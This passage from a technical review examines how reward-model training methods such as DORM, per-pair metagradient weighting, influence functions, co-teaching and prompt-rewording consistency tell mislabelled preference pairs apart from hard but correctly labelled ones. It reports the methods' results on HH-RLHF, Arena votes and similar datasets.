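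The same filter could also explain OffsetBias's low starting weight even if the labels are right. It keeps pairs on which at least one of two models disagreed with the label, and DORM's prior penalises such disagreement. DORM uses a different reward model, but language models tend to share a preference for detail and length, so OffsetBias probably had a high q from the start.

The later fall from 0.16 to 0.06 needs a different explanation, because it happened while the validation set was guiding the weights. If Zhang and colleagues sampled the validation set equally from the five sources, a fifth of it consisted of OffsetBias examples. Training on OffsetBias should help with those examples, but it may hurt on the other four-fifths. Suppose its gradient has a dot product of +0.5 with the validation gradient from its own source and −0.2 with the validation gradient from each of the others.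 The average is (0.5 − 0.8)/5 = −0.06, so the weight falls. If OffsetBias made up half of the validation set, the average would be +0.15 and the weight would rise, even though its labels would be no more correct.

Such a conflict is plausible with Magpie. In the Magpie pairs that Liu and colleagues used, ArmoRM's scores had decided the winning response. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, and they corrected for this by hand when selecting pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe their Magpie annotations only as synthetic. If a reward model also produced these, the labels, including the wrong ones, would be regular and easy for another reward model to predict. Magpie's rising weight might then reflect how predictable its labels are, and Magpie would also work against what a reward model learns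 from OffsetBias. A conflict with HelpSteer2 over length is less likely, because its helpfulness ratings hardly correlate with response length (0.08).

Converting binary labels to 0 and 4 may also have contributed. A reviewer might give the kookaburra answer a 2 for its one false claim, but DORM's conversion sets its target to 0. If the model predicts 2, the error is 2, and a shift of 0.01 in the prediction changes the squared error by about 0.04. The same shift changes it by about 0.02 when the error is 1. The weights of datasets with large errors are therefore more sensitive to small changes in the model. WildGuard's labels are also binary and its weight didn't change, so conversion alone can't explain the fall, but it would amplify the effect of hard examples.

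Finally, the reward model may have needed only a small amount of OffsetBias data. The OffsetBias pairs were made in two ways, so after a few thousand, the rest may add little. Because the weights have a fixed total, the dataset's share falls when the weights of other datasets rise. The main model also kept learning from the OffsetBias examples in the validation set. The penalty method multiplies the training loss by α = 10, so a training weight of 0.06 gives an OffsetBias response an effective weight of 0.6, while a validation response has a weight of 1. If the batches are equal in size, the model ended up learning more from the validation responses than from the 10,000 training responses. This may be why Chat Hard improved even as the weight of OffsetBias fell.

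Liu and colleagues' results suggest that giving OffsetBias its full weight does no great harm. Their mix also included HelpSteer2, Magpie and WildGuard data. They cut the Magpie pairs from about 350,000 to about 60,000 and kept all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs, which made up a tenth of the total. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.1 on RewardBench and 88.4 on Chat Hard, compared with 92.1 and 85.6 for DORM's best run with a larger model. The recipes differ in too many ways to credit OffsetBias with the higher scores. Neither group reports a run that leaves out only OffsetBias or fixes only its weight, which would show whether DORM was right to discount it.

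### The test on hard and noisy samples

Zhang and colleagues tried to show that their prior can tell hard samples from noisy ones. They built two groups of 1,000 samples from HelpSteer2.

| Group | How they built it | Average u | Average q | Prior weight, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Human scores of the two responses within 1 point of each other | 0.23 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Noisy | Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to human scores | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.62 |

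The last column applies the formula to each group's averages. The ratio of the hard group's weight to the noisy group's is exp(0.09 + 0.28γ), or about 1.45 at γ = 1 and 1.9 at γ = 2. The prior works for these two groups, whose weights overlap little. If u and q are independent and normally distributed within each group, a random hard sample gets a higher weight than a random noisy one about 95% of the time.

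However, these groups are easier to separate than real hard and noisy examples. The "hard" samples are pairs whose scores differ by at most one point, which is a weak sign of difficulty. About 29% of HelpSteer2's training pairs have identical helpfulness scores, so this definition covers a large and ordinary part of the data. DORM also predicts each response's rating separately, so two competent answers that both deserve a 3 form a close pair, but each may be easy to rate.

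The "noisy" samples were made by adding random noise to scores, which favours the method. The noise moves a score away from the prediction, which raises q by construction, but it seldom reverses a clear preference. If two responses are 3 points apart and both scores receive independent noise, their order changes in only about 2% of cases, before any clipping to the ends of the scale. Most of these samples would not count as noisy if that meant a pair had the wrong label.

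The uncertainty u is calculated from the model's predictions for a prompt and response, without the label, so adding noise to a score can't lower u unless the model then trains on the altered score. The lower average u in the noisy group most likely means that the two groups contained different kinds of responses. If u were equal in both groups, the ratio of the weights at γ = 1 would fall from 1.45 to 1.32.

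Zhang and colleagues did not test misleading pairs. They expect noisy samples to have low u, "as the model is confident in its incorrect prediction", and high disagreement with the correct label. The warfarin pair fits this description, since its label is correct and the model is confidently wrong. The prior would therefore group such a pair with the noise, and if the model were confident enough, the pair would get a lower weight than the average noisy sample in the table.

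They acknowledge that the prior is imperfect and rely on the bilevel stage to restore the weight of useful hard cases. Because each dataset has a single weight, that stage can't raise the weight of the warfarin pair without also raising the weight of every other pair in its dataset, including the mislabeled ones.

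## What happened when every example had its own weight?

DORM gives a misleading pair the same weight as every mislabelled pair in its dataset. Driss and colleagues instead give each pair its own weight, computed from metagradients through stretches of training. In their preprint, the learned weights lowered test loss on almost every pool of data they tried, but sometimes overfitted the validation set. One of their theorems describes a case where the best policy is to drop correctly labelled examples.

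### The votes and the two targets

Most of the training data are votes from Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two models and picks one. Visitors can also declare a tie or reject both replies, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. Driss and colleagues combined two public releases, the newer of which holds 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) collected between April and July 2025. They kept only single-turn conversations and dropped the ties, so the pool lacks the pairs that voters found too close to choose between.

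| Data | Pairs | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 155,577 | Arena users |
| Bot votes | 10,000 | Bots and adversarial users, as flagged by Arena |
| Synthetic labels | 155,577 | Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on the same pairs as the human votes |
| Expert | 3,000 validation, 547 test | Arena users, on sophisticated and specialised prompts |
| STEM (science, coding and mathematics) | 6,796 validation, 6,796 test | Hired annotators with relevant qualifications, and checks of mathematical correctness |

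The two targets, Expert and STEM, are the domains on which the reward model should do well. The weights depend on the validation pairs of one target at a time.

Developers can trust the labels more for the STEM target than for Arena Expert. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes Arena Expert as containing only the hardest prompts from expert users. This filters the prompts, but the labels are still individual votes, which may reflect the general pool's preference for long or well-formatted answers. A hard prompt also doesn't always produce a hard pair, since one of two answers to a difficult tax question can be plainly better. The STEM labels come from a different and stricter process, so the STEM results are better evidence about label quality.

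The default reward model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each training run goes through the data once, and a separate set of 100 pairs is used to decide when to stop.

### Results on the STEM target

Training on all 155,577 votes with equal weights gave a test loss of 0.663 on STEM. A model that assigns 50% to every pair gets 0.693, so the reward model learned very little about judging science and code from the votes alone. When each vote had its own learned weight, the loss fell to 0.557.

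Driss and colleagues report loss, not accuracy. For a sense of scale, a model that was equally confident about every pair, and exactly as accurate as its confidence implied, would reach a loss of 0.663 by getting 62% of pairs right and 0.557 by getting 75% right. The real change in accuracy could be smaller, because better-calibrated margins lower the loss without changing which response the model prefers.

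A separate experiment on the same pool compared learned weights with three attribution methods. These methods estimate how much each training pair affected a model's validation loss, and the developer then keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains again.

- TracIn adds up the dot products between the pair's gradient and the validation gradient at several points in training.
- Influence functions take the same dot product but first correct for how the rest of the training data would respond to a change in the parameters.
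- TRAK compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers and makes a similar correction with the compressed gradients.

Driss and colleagues tried keeping between 10% and 99% of the pairs. They repeated the kept pairs until the training set was back to its original size, so every run took the same number of steps. TRAK did best of the three, with a loss of 0.619, but learned weights reached a lower loss of 0.578. For a calibrated model, as described above, these losses correspond to ranking about 69% and 73 or 74% of pairs correctly.

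The 0.557 and the 0.619 come from different runs, so they are not comparable. In the attribution experiment, learned weights cut the loss by 15%, which puts the unweighted baseline at about 0.68, worse than the 0.663 in the other run. Across four training pools, learned weights beat the best attribution method by 0.025 to 0.041. Each result for a given share of kept pairs comes from a single random seed, so the smaller leads are less certain.

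Driss and colleagues tested whether learned weights help more than extra training on the validation pairs, a question Zhang and colleagues left open for DORM. They started with 33,000 human votes and a fixed budget of STEM pairs, which they used entirely for training, used entirely for validation, or split, with 250 pairs for validation and the rest for training. The split had the lowest test loss at every budget they tried. So the weights add something that direct training on the same pairs doesn't, and a few hundred validation pairs are enough to get a benefit. However, a set of 250 will contain few unusual pairs, and average loss over a large test set is a poor measure of how well the model handles them.

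### Bot votes and synthetic labels

Driss and colleagues mixed the 10,000 bot votes with between 10,000 and 100,000 human votes and trained for the Expert target. The bot votes hurt performance under plain training, especially when they made up a large share of the pool. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases. During optimisation, the weights on bot votes also tended to fall relative to those on human votes.

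This is good evidence that the method finds a harmful group without being told which pairs belong to it, but weaker evidence that it finds wrong labels. A script that always votes for the left-hand answer picks the better response about half the time if the order is random, so a bot pool could easily contain thousands of correct labels, which a perfect label checker would leave alone. The drift could come from the method detecting wrong labels, or it could come from the prompts, if bots tend to send short or repetitive ones that are no use for learning about expert questions. Relabelling the bot pairs correctly and learning the weights again would separate the two explanations, but Driss and colleagues do not report such a run.

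Gemini 3 Flash produced the synthetic labels by picking a winner for every pair in the human pool, and its choice matched the human vote 68% of the time. Some mismatches are expected because people also disagree with each other. If voters split 75–25 on every pair, a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would match a single human vote only 75% of the time. Under that assumption, a 68% match means that Gemini chose the majority's favourite on about 86% of pairs.

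Driss and colleagues then trained for the Expert target on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 Gemini labels, or on both. Without weights, the human votes alone did best and the Gemini labels alone did worst. With learned weights, the Gemini labels alone came much closer to matching the human votes' performance, and the combination beat either alone. This may be the preprint's most useful result for a developer with a limited annotation budget. But it doesn't show whether the weights suppressed Gemini's mistakes or emphasised the pairs whose topics resemble the Expert prompts.

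Driss and colleagues did not compare pair-level weights with one weight per dataset. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models trained on a mix of real and synthetic multi-turn interactions. Its method, which weights each interaction separately, beat ScaleBiO, which uses coarser weights. Both used the same bilevel objective and validation data, so the gain came from weighting each interaction separately. It is unclear whether this gain carries over to preference pairs, because having more weights also makes overfitting easier.

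### Larger models and a ranking target

Learning weights with a 7-billion-parameter model would take a lot of compute, so Driss and colleagues learned them with a half-billion-parameter model and reused them unchanged for larger models. The pool consisted of 45,000 human votes and 5,000 STEM pairs. Reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all improved over unweighted training, both with one weight per pair and with a function that computes weights from text features. The weights must therefore reflect something about the data that matters to models of different sizes. But a 7-billion-parameter model may be able to learn from a subtle proof that is too hard for a model 14 times smaller, and the small model's weights don't account for that. Learning the weights with the 7-billion-parameter model would show how much performance is lost by reusing the small model's weights.

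On the 45,000 votes with up to 2,000 STEM pairs added, the text-feature function did about as well as a separate weight for every pair. Since this function has little ability to check whether a label is right, much of the improvement on STEM probably comes from favouring relevant topics and styles. Alternatively, the pair-level weights may have caught some wrong labels, but overfitting may have cancelled out the benefit.

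The most unusual experiment replaces the validation loss with a ranking. Arena's data record which language model wrote each response, so a reward model's average score for each language model produces a leaderboard. Driss and colleagues compared it with the leaderboard that the human votes imply, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. Ranks jump from one whole number to the next and have no useful derivative, so the method needs a smooth substitute. The soft rank of model i is

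1 + Σ σ((u_j − u_i)/τ), summed over all other models j,

where u is a model's average score and τ sets the smoothness. Three models with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get soft ranks of 1.39, 2 and 2.61 at τ = 1, and approach 1, 2 and 3 as τ shrinks.

| Training method | Correlation, one split | Mean rank error, one split | Median correlation, nine splits | Median rank error, nine splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
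| Bradley-Terry loss, no learned weights | 0.541 | 7.91 | 0.83 | 9.33 |
| Bradley-Terry loss, weights learned for validation loss | 0.565 | 7.67 | 0.88 | 7.89 |
| Bradley-Terry loss, weights learned for the ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 | 0.95 | 6.17 |
| Direct training on the soft ranking | 0.325 | 9.05 | | |

Each split held out a different set of language models. Results vary a lot between splits, but the methods rank in the same order in both experiments. In another run, a function of text features was fitted on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000. It raised the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 achieved with pair-level weights.

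Changing the target changes which pairs are valuable, even though the labels stay the same. Weak models sometimes write the better answer, and a voter who recognizes this casts a correct vote that contradicts the leaderboard. Training on that vote raises the weak model's scores, so tuning the weights to match the leaderboard could reduce the vote's weight. The leaderboard comes from the votes, so the weights are also tuned to reproduce any bias that most voters share.

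### Overfitting to the Expert target

With the Expert target and all 155,577 human votes, the first few updates to the weights improved the test loss. Later updates kept lowering the validation loss but did not help on the test pairs. Driss and colleagues call this "notable overfitting" and report the same for the pools with 60,000 and 100,000 human votes plus bots. They also suspect some overfitting in the mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 Gemini labels.

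This is unsurprising because the method sets 155,577 weights using 3,000 validation pairs, or about 52 weights per pair. On STEM, it sets 23 per pair. Each expert label is also a single vote, so the weights can fit the validation voters' mistakes. If a careless expert picked the wrong answer to a chemistry question, training pairs that push the reward model towards that answer gain weight.

Early stopping limits the damage, but it relies on 100 pairs. At 65% accuracy, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 2 with the 547 test pairs, so small differences on Expert are hard to measure. The text-feature function has far fewer parameters and might overfit less, but Driss and colleagues tested it only on the STEM and ranking targets.

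Overfitting makes a hard pair's weight depend partly on which validation pairs the developer happened to collect. Two correct votes of the same kind can get different weights because one resembles a particular validation pair. A developer who wants to use the weights to judge labels would need to relearn them with a fresh validation set and keep only the conclusions that hold both times.

### The length audit

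Driss and colleagues got very poor results when they kept only a small number of the highest-scoring pairs. To find out why, they counted how often the preferred response was the shorter one. In the full pool of votes, it was shorter 40.3% of the time.

| Method | Prefer shorter, 10% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Prefer shorter, 90% kept | Test loss, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.739 | 41.7% | 0.643 |
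| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.764 | 41.3% | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.023 | 40.1% | 0.619 |

A random 10% kept the share at 39.9%, so TracIn's selection doubled it. In the main text, Driss and colleagues say the skew is towards longer responses, but their counts show the opposite. A loss of 1.74 is far worse than guessing. Scoring the wrong response 1.5 higher on every test pair would give about that loss, but fewer, more confident errors could produce the same average.

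Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to treat brevity as a sign of quality and then failed on pairs where the longer answer was better. They caution that their audit shows that selection shifted the data, but not that the shift caused the higher loss or that length was the reason for the original votes. Their results support this caution, since influence functions produced a slightly higher loss than TracIn with a much smaller skew. Keeping 10% of the pairs also means training on each one ten times, which makes memorisation more likely whatever their length.

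A plausible reason for the skew is that most votes favour the longer response. A model that learns this pattern gives negative margins to votes for shorter responses, and a negative margin produces a larger gradient. TracIn's raw dot product grows with gradient size, so its extreme scores would tend to go to pairs the model gets wrong. Influence functions and TRAK correct for part of this. If the explanation is right, an attribution method can also err by collecting too many hard pairs. Votes for a short answer over a long one include many misleading pairs that a developer wants to keep, such as the one-line warfarin warning. But a model trained mostly on such votes learns a new shortcut, much as Park and colleagues warned about training a reward model on counter-examples alone.

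The audit covers the three selection methods. Driss and colleagues do not report the same counts for their learned weights.

### When the best weights drop correct examples

The preprint also contains three theorems about a much simpler learner, a linear regression that predicts a number from two useful features and many weak irrelevant ones. Driss and colleagues analyse an ideal selector instead of gradually updated weights. It tries every subset of the training examples of a fixed size, fits the regression to each, and keeps the subset with the lowest loss on a small validation set with correct labels. They state that the theorems don't show that a metagradient method would find this subset.

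The first theorem concerns small, regular errors like those a biased judge makes. About half of the training labels contain an error that depends on an irrelevant feature. These errors all push in the same direction, so more data doesn't help plain training. Fine-tuning on the few validation examples can't undo the bias either. The ideal selector's error shrinks to zero as the pool grows, provided it keeps less than half of the data.

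In the second theorem, the wrong labels are wildly wrong. Any subset with even one of them fits the validation examples badly, while clean subsets are unaffected, so the selector ends up with clean data whenever enough of it exists. If it keeps a share α of n examples, with α below one half, it succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2n(½ − α)²).

For α = 0.4, that is 86% with 100 examples and practically certain with 1,000.

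The theorem fits preference data poorly because it allows label errors of any size, while a flipped preference label can only reverse the winner. It also guarantees only that the examples the selector keeps are clean, not that the selector keeps every clean example. Out of 1,000 examples, about 500 are clean and the selector keeps 400, so it discards around 100 correct labels, and the theorem doesn't restrict which ones.

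In the third theorem, dropping data helps even though every label is correct. The many irrelevant features make the regression underestimate the effects of the two useful ones. The second useful feature has about three times the true effect of the first, but it hardly varies in the target domain. For preference pairs, the first feature could represent how much clearer one response is than the other, and the second how much more accurate it is. The target domain would then be a validation set of easy prompts, to which nearly all responses are accurate.

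1. Training on everything, with α = 0.4, shrinks both estimated effects to about 71% of their true size. This leaves about 8% of the variation in the target labels unexplained.
2. Consider a selector that keeps only examples in which both features point the same way, so that the clearer response is also the more accurate one. The regression then gets the effect of clarity exactly right and halves the effect of accuracy.
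3. Accuracy barely varies in the target domain, so the mistake costs almost nothing there, and the error tends to zero.

The pairs that this selector drops are the ones in which the clearer response is less accurate. These are misleading pairs with correct labels.

Driss and colleagues then change the target so that both features vary equally. No subset of the chosen size can now beat training on everything. By their formulas, the selection that was perfect for the narrow target leaves 23% of the variation unexplained, compared with 8% for the full data. A developer whose validation set contains only easy prompts would see the good result on the narrow target and have no warning of the worse result on the broader one.

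A low weight, then, means that a pair is unhelpful for the chosen target. For example, its label may be wrong, its topic may be irrelevant, or it may conflict with the target's style. For models that handle both images and text, *SkillRater* (2026) trains separate raters for visual understanding, text recognition and STEM, because a single learned rater relies on one validation objective and trades one ability off against another.

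### Flagged pairs that people judged correct

We can use influence functions to examine this ambiguity in preference data directly. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. They then ranked the training pairs by how much each one raised the loss on a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short.

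The ranking separated flipped from unflipped labels with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same training data and flipped labels but a validation set from HelpSteer2, the score fell to 0.62.

Even at 0.80, the method must flag about 34% of the unflipped labels to catch 80% of the flipped ones. Because flipped labels are rare, it would flag roughly 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 unflipped ones, so about six in seven flagged pairs kept their original label. Some of those original labels are themselves wrong, but a developer who deleted every flagged pair would lose many correctly labeled ones.

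Min and colleagues also applied the method to HH-RLHF without artificial flips and asked people to judge the 100 pairs ranked most harmful.

| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful for the concise validation set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method concentrated label errors more than threefold among the pairs it ranked as most harmful, so it is useful for choosing pairs for human review. But 38 of those pairs had correct labels. When the short answer always wins in the validation set, the method counts a correct vote for a long answer as harmful.

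When Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the most harmful pairs in the flipped training data and retrained, accuracy rose by up to 14% on the concise set but fell slightly on a set where the longer answer was better. They consider this trade-off favourable, and it may be for a developer who wants to remove length bias. However, the lost accuracy was on valid examples that the validation set did not represent.

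### Hard votes with correct labels

Driss and colleagues did not test whether hard, correct human votes kept their weight. No expert relabelled the votes that lost weight, so there is no count to compare with Min and colleagues' 47 and 38. They also did not report the learned weights by margin or response length.

Arena data make such a test difficult. Different pairs almost never share a prompt, and each pair has one vote, so voter agreement can't identify the close pairs. Gemini labels are available for all 155,577 votes, so it would be easy to compare the weights of votes that Gemini agreed with to the weights of those it didn't. But Gemini may prefer the same polished wrong answers as the reward model, and the comparison would then count correct votes on misleading pairs as errors.

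The improvements in test loss can't settle the matter because they are averages. Suppose one test pair in fifty is misleading, and the learned weights raise the loss on those pairs from 1.0 to 1.7 while lowering it by 0.1 on all the others. The average would still improve by 0.084, more than twice the largest lead over TRAK.

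## Which other signals can separate wrong labels from hard examples?

Weights learned from a validation set protect a hard pair only if the set contains a similar pair. Other methods use signals such as the size of a pair's loss, a second model's prediction, or whether a model still prefers the same response after the prompt is reworded. Most of these signals depend heavily on the margin, so they tend to be similar for a correct label on a misleading pair and a wrong label on an easy one. Some add information that could distinguish the two.

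### The size of the loss

The conflict that Ren and colleagues described, between trusting low-loss examples and emphasising high-loss ones, also appears in work on preference data.

The simplest rule that trusts a low loss sets the weight to σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. DORM's prior, which penalises labels far from a confident prediction, follows a similar logic. Distributionally robust optimisation does the opposite. It trains a model for the worst case among all data mixtures close to the training data, so that no group of examples gets neglected. As Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, the worst mixture weights each example in proportion to e^(loss/λ), where λ controls how strongly high losses count, if a standard measure called KL divergence defines what "close" means.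 With the Bradley-Terry loss and λ = 1, this weight is

e^(−log σ(m)) = 1/σ(m),

which is the reciprocal of the low-loss weight. The table applies both rules to the invented pairs from the start.

| Pair | Margin | Low-loss weight | Robust weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair, correct label | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Close pair, correct label | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Close pair, wrong label | −0.2 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
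| Easy pair, wrong label | −1.5 | 0.18 | 5.48 |
| Misleading pair, correct label | −1.5 | 0.18 | 5.48 |

The low-loss rule gives the easy correct pair about five times the weight of the misleading pair, while the robust rule gives it about a fifth of the misleading pair's weight. Neither rule distinguishes between the pairs in the last two rows.

Zhu and colleagues warn that a few mislabelled examples with very large losses can dominate robust training. Their method, DoRA, multiplies each loss by an estimate of how closely the responses resemble ones that people preferred. Small classifiers trained to tell chosen responses from rejected ones produce the estimate. On HH-RLHF, adding DoRA to DPO cut the share of lost comparisons from 23.5% to 21.4% with one base model and from 23.7% to 20.9% with another. But the classifiers learn from the same preference labels. If annotators usually chose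 long answers, the classifiers would probably give a one-line warning about warfarin a low score, and DoRA would down-weight it.

The low-loss rule helped DPO when Qu and colleagues tested it on randomly flipped labels. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and used GPT-5.1 to compare each trained model's answers with those of plain DPO. The model with σ(m) weights won 38 to 64% of the comparisons, lost 9 to 18% and tied the rest.

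Random flips are easier to detect, though, because a flipped label on an easy pair contradicts the labels on many similar pairs. Systematic errors can give correct labels a higher loss than wrong ones. In the earlier example of a crowd that likes good formatting, the reward model learned a score gap of −0.99 for the warfarin warning, so a correct label on that pair has a loss of 1.31 and a wrong one 0.32. The low-loss rule would give the correct label a weight of 0.27 and the wrong label 0.73, which would strengthen the crowd's mistake.

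### Two models that select each other's data

A model that selects its own training pairs by loss tends to keep the pairs that fit its current mistakes. Co-teaching, a 2018 method for learning with noisy labels, tries to avoid this by training two networks side by side, each on examples that have low loss under the other. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to reward models in a method called Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which repeats three steps.

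1. At the start of each pass over the data, sort the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so that both models see easy pairs first.
2. For each batch, let each model compute the loss on every pair and select a fixed share with the lowest losses.
3. Train each model only on the pairs that the other one selected.

Each pair therefore has a weight of 1 or 0 for each model at each step. Zhang and colleagues discard 20% of each batch when they flip 0% or 20% of the labels, and 30% when they flip 40%. With 40% flipped, even a perfect selector would leave 10 wrong labels in every 70 pairs it kept. On a dataset with no wrong labels, the method would discard a fifth of the valid pairs, mostly hard ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate beforehand by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data.

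They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF and on Skywork-Reward, the curated mixture by Liu and colleagues, after flipping labels at random. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Flipped labels | HH-RLHF, plain | HH-RLHF, CRM | Skywork-Reward, plain | Skywork-Reward, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5 | 77.6 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| 20% | 65.8 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| 40% | 64.4 | 74.4 | 60.6 | 69.4 |

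On Skywork-Reward, CRM gained 2.3 points without added flips and about 9 points with them, as expected if it filters out flipped labels. On HH-RLHF, the gain was largest with no added flips (11.1 points), so most of it does not come from handling the injected noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original datasets contain unreliable labels. The easy-to-hard ordering also contributes, since removing it lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.6 points. Skywork-Reward includes the OffsetBias pairs, so this test had many misleading pairs, but the Chat Hard score could have fallen even if the overall score rose.

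The second model clearly matters. With 40% of labels flipped, CRM scored 74.4, compared with 67.6 for a single model that filtered its own batches. But a second model corrects only the mistakes that the two models don't share. If each model wrongly assigns a high loss to 20% of valid hard pairs and their mistakes are independent, both models reject 4% of those pairs. If both overrate length and formatting, they make nearly the same mistakes, and the share that both reject is close to 20%.

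Combining different model families could reduce such overlap. With no added flips, a Llama model and a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters each scored 78.8 together on RewardBench, compared with 77.6 for two Llama models and 77.2 for two Qwen models. The small improvement may mean that the two families make similar mistakes or that their different mistakes have little effect on the benchmark score.

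### Behaviour over the course of training

Tracking a pair throughout training can reveal more than a single loss value, and several methods for classification data use this idea. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) computes the average probability that a model gives to an example's label across passes over the data, and how much that probability varies. Examples with a low average and little variation are often mislabelled, while examples with high variation are ambiguous and can help the model generalise. The area under the margin method, also from 2020, averages the margin over training and uses deliberately mislabelled examples to set a cut-off.

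Second-split forgetting (2022) is the most relevant of these to rare pairs. It trains a model on half of the data, continues training on the other half, and records how soon the model forgets each example from the first half. The model tends to forget mislabelled examples quickly and rare valid ones more slowly.

A pair's training history could help separate wrong labels from hard examples. For example, the correctly labelled warfarin pair might have margins of −1.5, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 after each of four passes. The mislabelled leap-year pair might have margins of −1.5, −1.8, −1.6 and −1.0, rising at the end only because the model starts to memorise the wrong label. The margins are equal after the first pass, but their averages over all four are −0.33 and −1.48. This works only if other training pairs teach the model that a short warning can beat polished bad advice. The pair on the Faroese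 subjunctive has no related pairs to help the model in this way. Reward models also often train for only one to three passes, which gives few margins to average.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the mean and variance of each preference pair's loss during training and sorted the pairs into groups they call robust (low loss), non-robust (high loss and low accuracy) and ambiguous (highly variable loss and near-random predictions). They trained separate reward models on equal-sized subsets of each group, used each reward model to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare the language models' answers with reference answers.

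| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness, won | Helpfulness, lost | Harmlessness, won | Harmlessness, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs only | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust pairs only | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs only | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

They treat both non-robust and ambiguous pairs as noise, but their inspection found that the ambiguous group includes some pairs whose two responses people struggle to tell apart. Some of these pairs presumably have correct labels. It is also unclear how many non-robust labels are wrong. If most were, a reward model trained only on this group should have learned reversed preferences, and the language model trained with it should have lost far more often. On harmlessness, that language model lost 20.0% of comparisons, about the same as with the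 full dataset. Many of the labels may have been valid, or the reward model may have learned little from them.

Qu and colleagues describe two methods from 2026 that learn weights from several such signals. MetaPO uses how a pair's margin changes over time, how much learning fluctuates, and how far the model is from its reference model. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* uses preference consistency, learning difficulty and generation confidence. These features could separate the two invented histories above, which a rule based on the margin alone could not. But Qu and colleagues note that such methods usually need a validation set with fairly reliable labels, so they have the same blind spots as other methods that learn weights from such a set.

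### Stability when the prompt is reworded

Qu and colleagues designed their method, PACMR-DPO, to work without clean validation labels. They assume that a model's preference between two responses should stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning.

1. A small neural network reads the pair's margin and the sum of the scores of its two responses. Under DPO, a response's score reflects how much likelier it has become relative to the reference model. The network outputs a slope a and an offset b, and the pair's weight is σ(a × margin + b). Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which is the low-loss rule.
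2. A translation system turns some training prompts into Chinese and back into English, while the responses stay the same.
3. If the model gives one response at least a 60% chance of winning under the original prompt, that response becomes the provisional winner. Pairs with less clear predictions drop out of this check.
4. The method adjusts the small network so that training with the new weights makes the model more likely to pick the same winner under the reworded prompt.

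Steps 3 and 4 do not use the recorded label, although it still affects the training loss that the weights multiply. Step 4 needs the same kind of dot product as the one-step rule by Ren and colleagues. To save memory, the method estimates this dot product by moving the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the consistency loss and comparing the training losses at the two points.

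Qu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with this method. With 20%, 30% and 40% of labels randomly flipped, it beat plain DPO on 62%, 61% and 61% of TL;DR prompts and on 65%, 74% and 41% of HH-RLHF prompts, and many of the other comparisons were ties. A version that used clean validation pairs instead of the consistency check was never more than 1.5 percentage points ahead, and it was 9 points behind on TL;DR at 20% flips. The last column below, calculated from their average learned weights for flipped and unflipped pairs, gives the share of the total weight that still belongs to flipped labels.

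| Dataset | Flipped labels | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped | Flipped labels' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

The weights separate flipped from unflipped labels less well as noise increases. On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, they barely separate the two groups, although some "unflipped" labels were probably wrong from the start, which narrows the measured gap. The method still won 41% of comparisons there and lost only 17%, so most of its improvement over plain DPO must come from something other than finding flipped labels.

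Qu and colleagues also checked whether rewording preserves a model's preferences, using a DPO model trained without added flips. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that passed the filter at the 60% threshold, the model's preference stayed the same for 97% but matched the published label for only 76%. For at least 22% of these pairs, the model kept the same preference under both wordings and disagreed with the label. These disagreements include both wrong labels and consistent model errors. For example, a model that overrates polished dosage advice will probably still overrate it after the question about ibuprofen is translated into Chinese and back.

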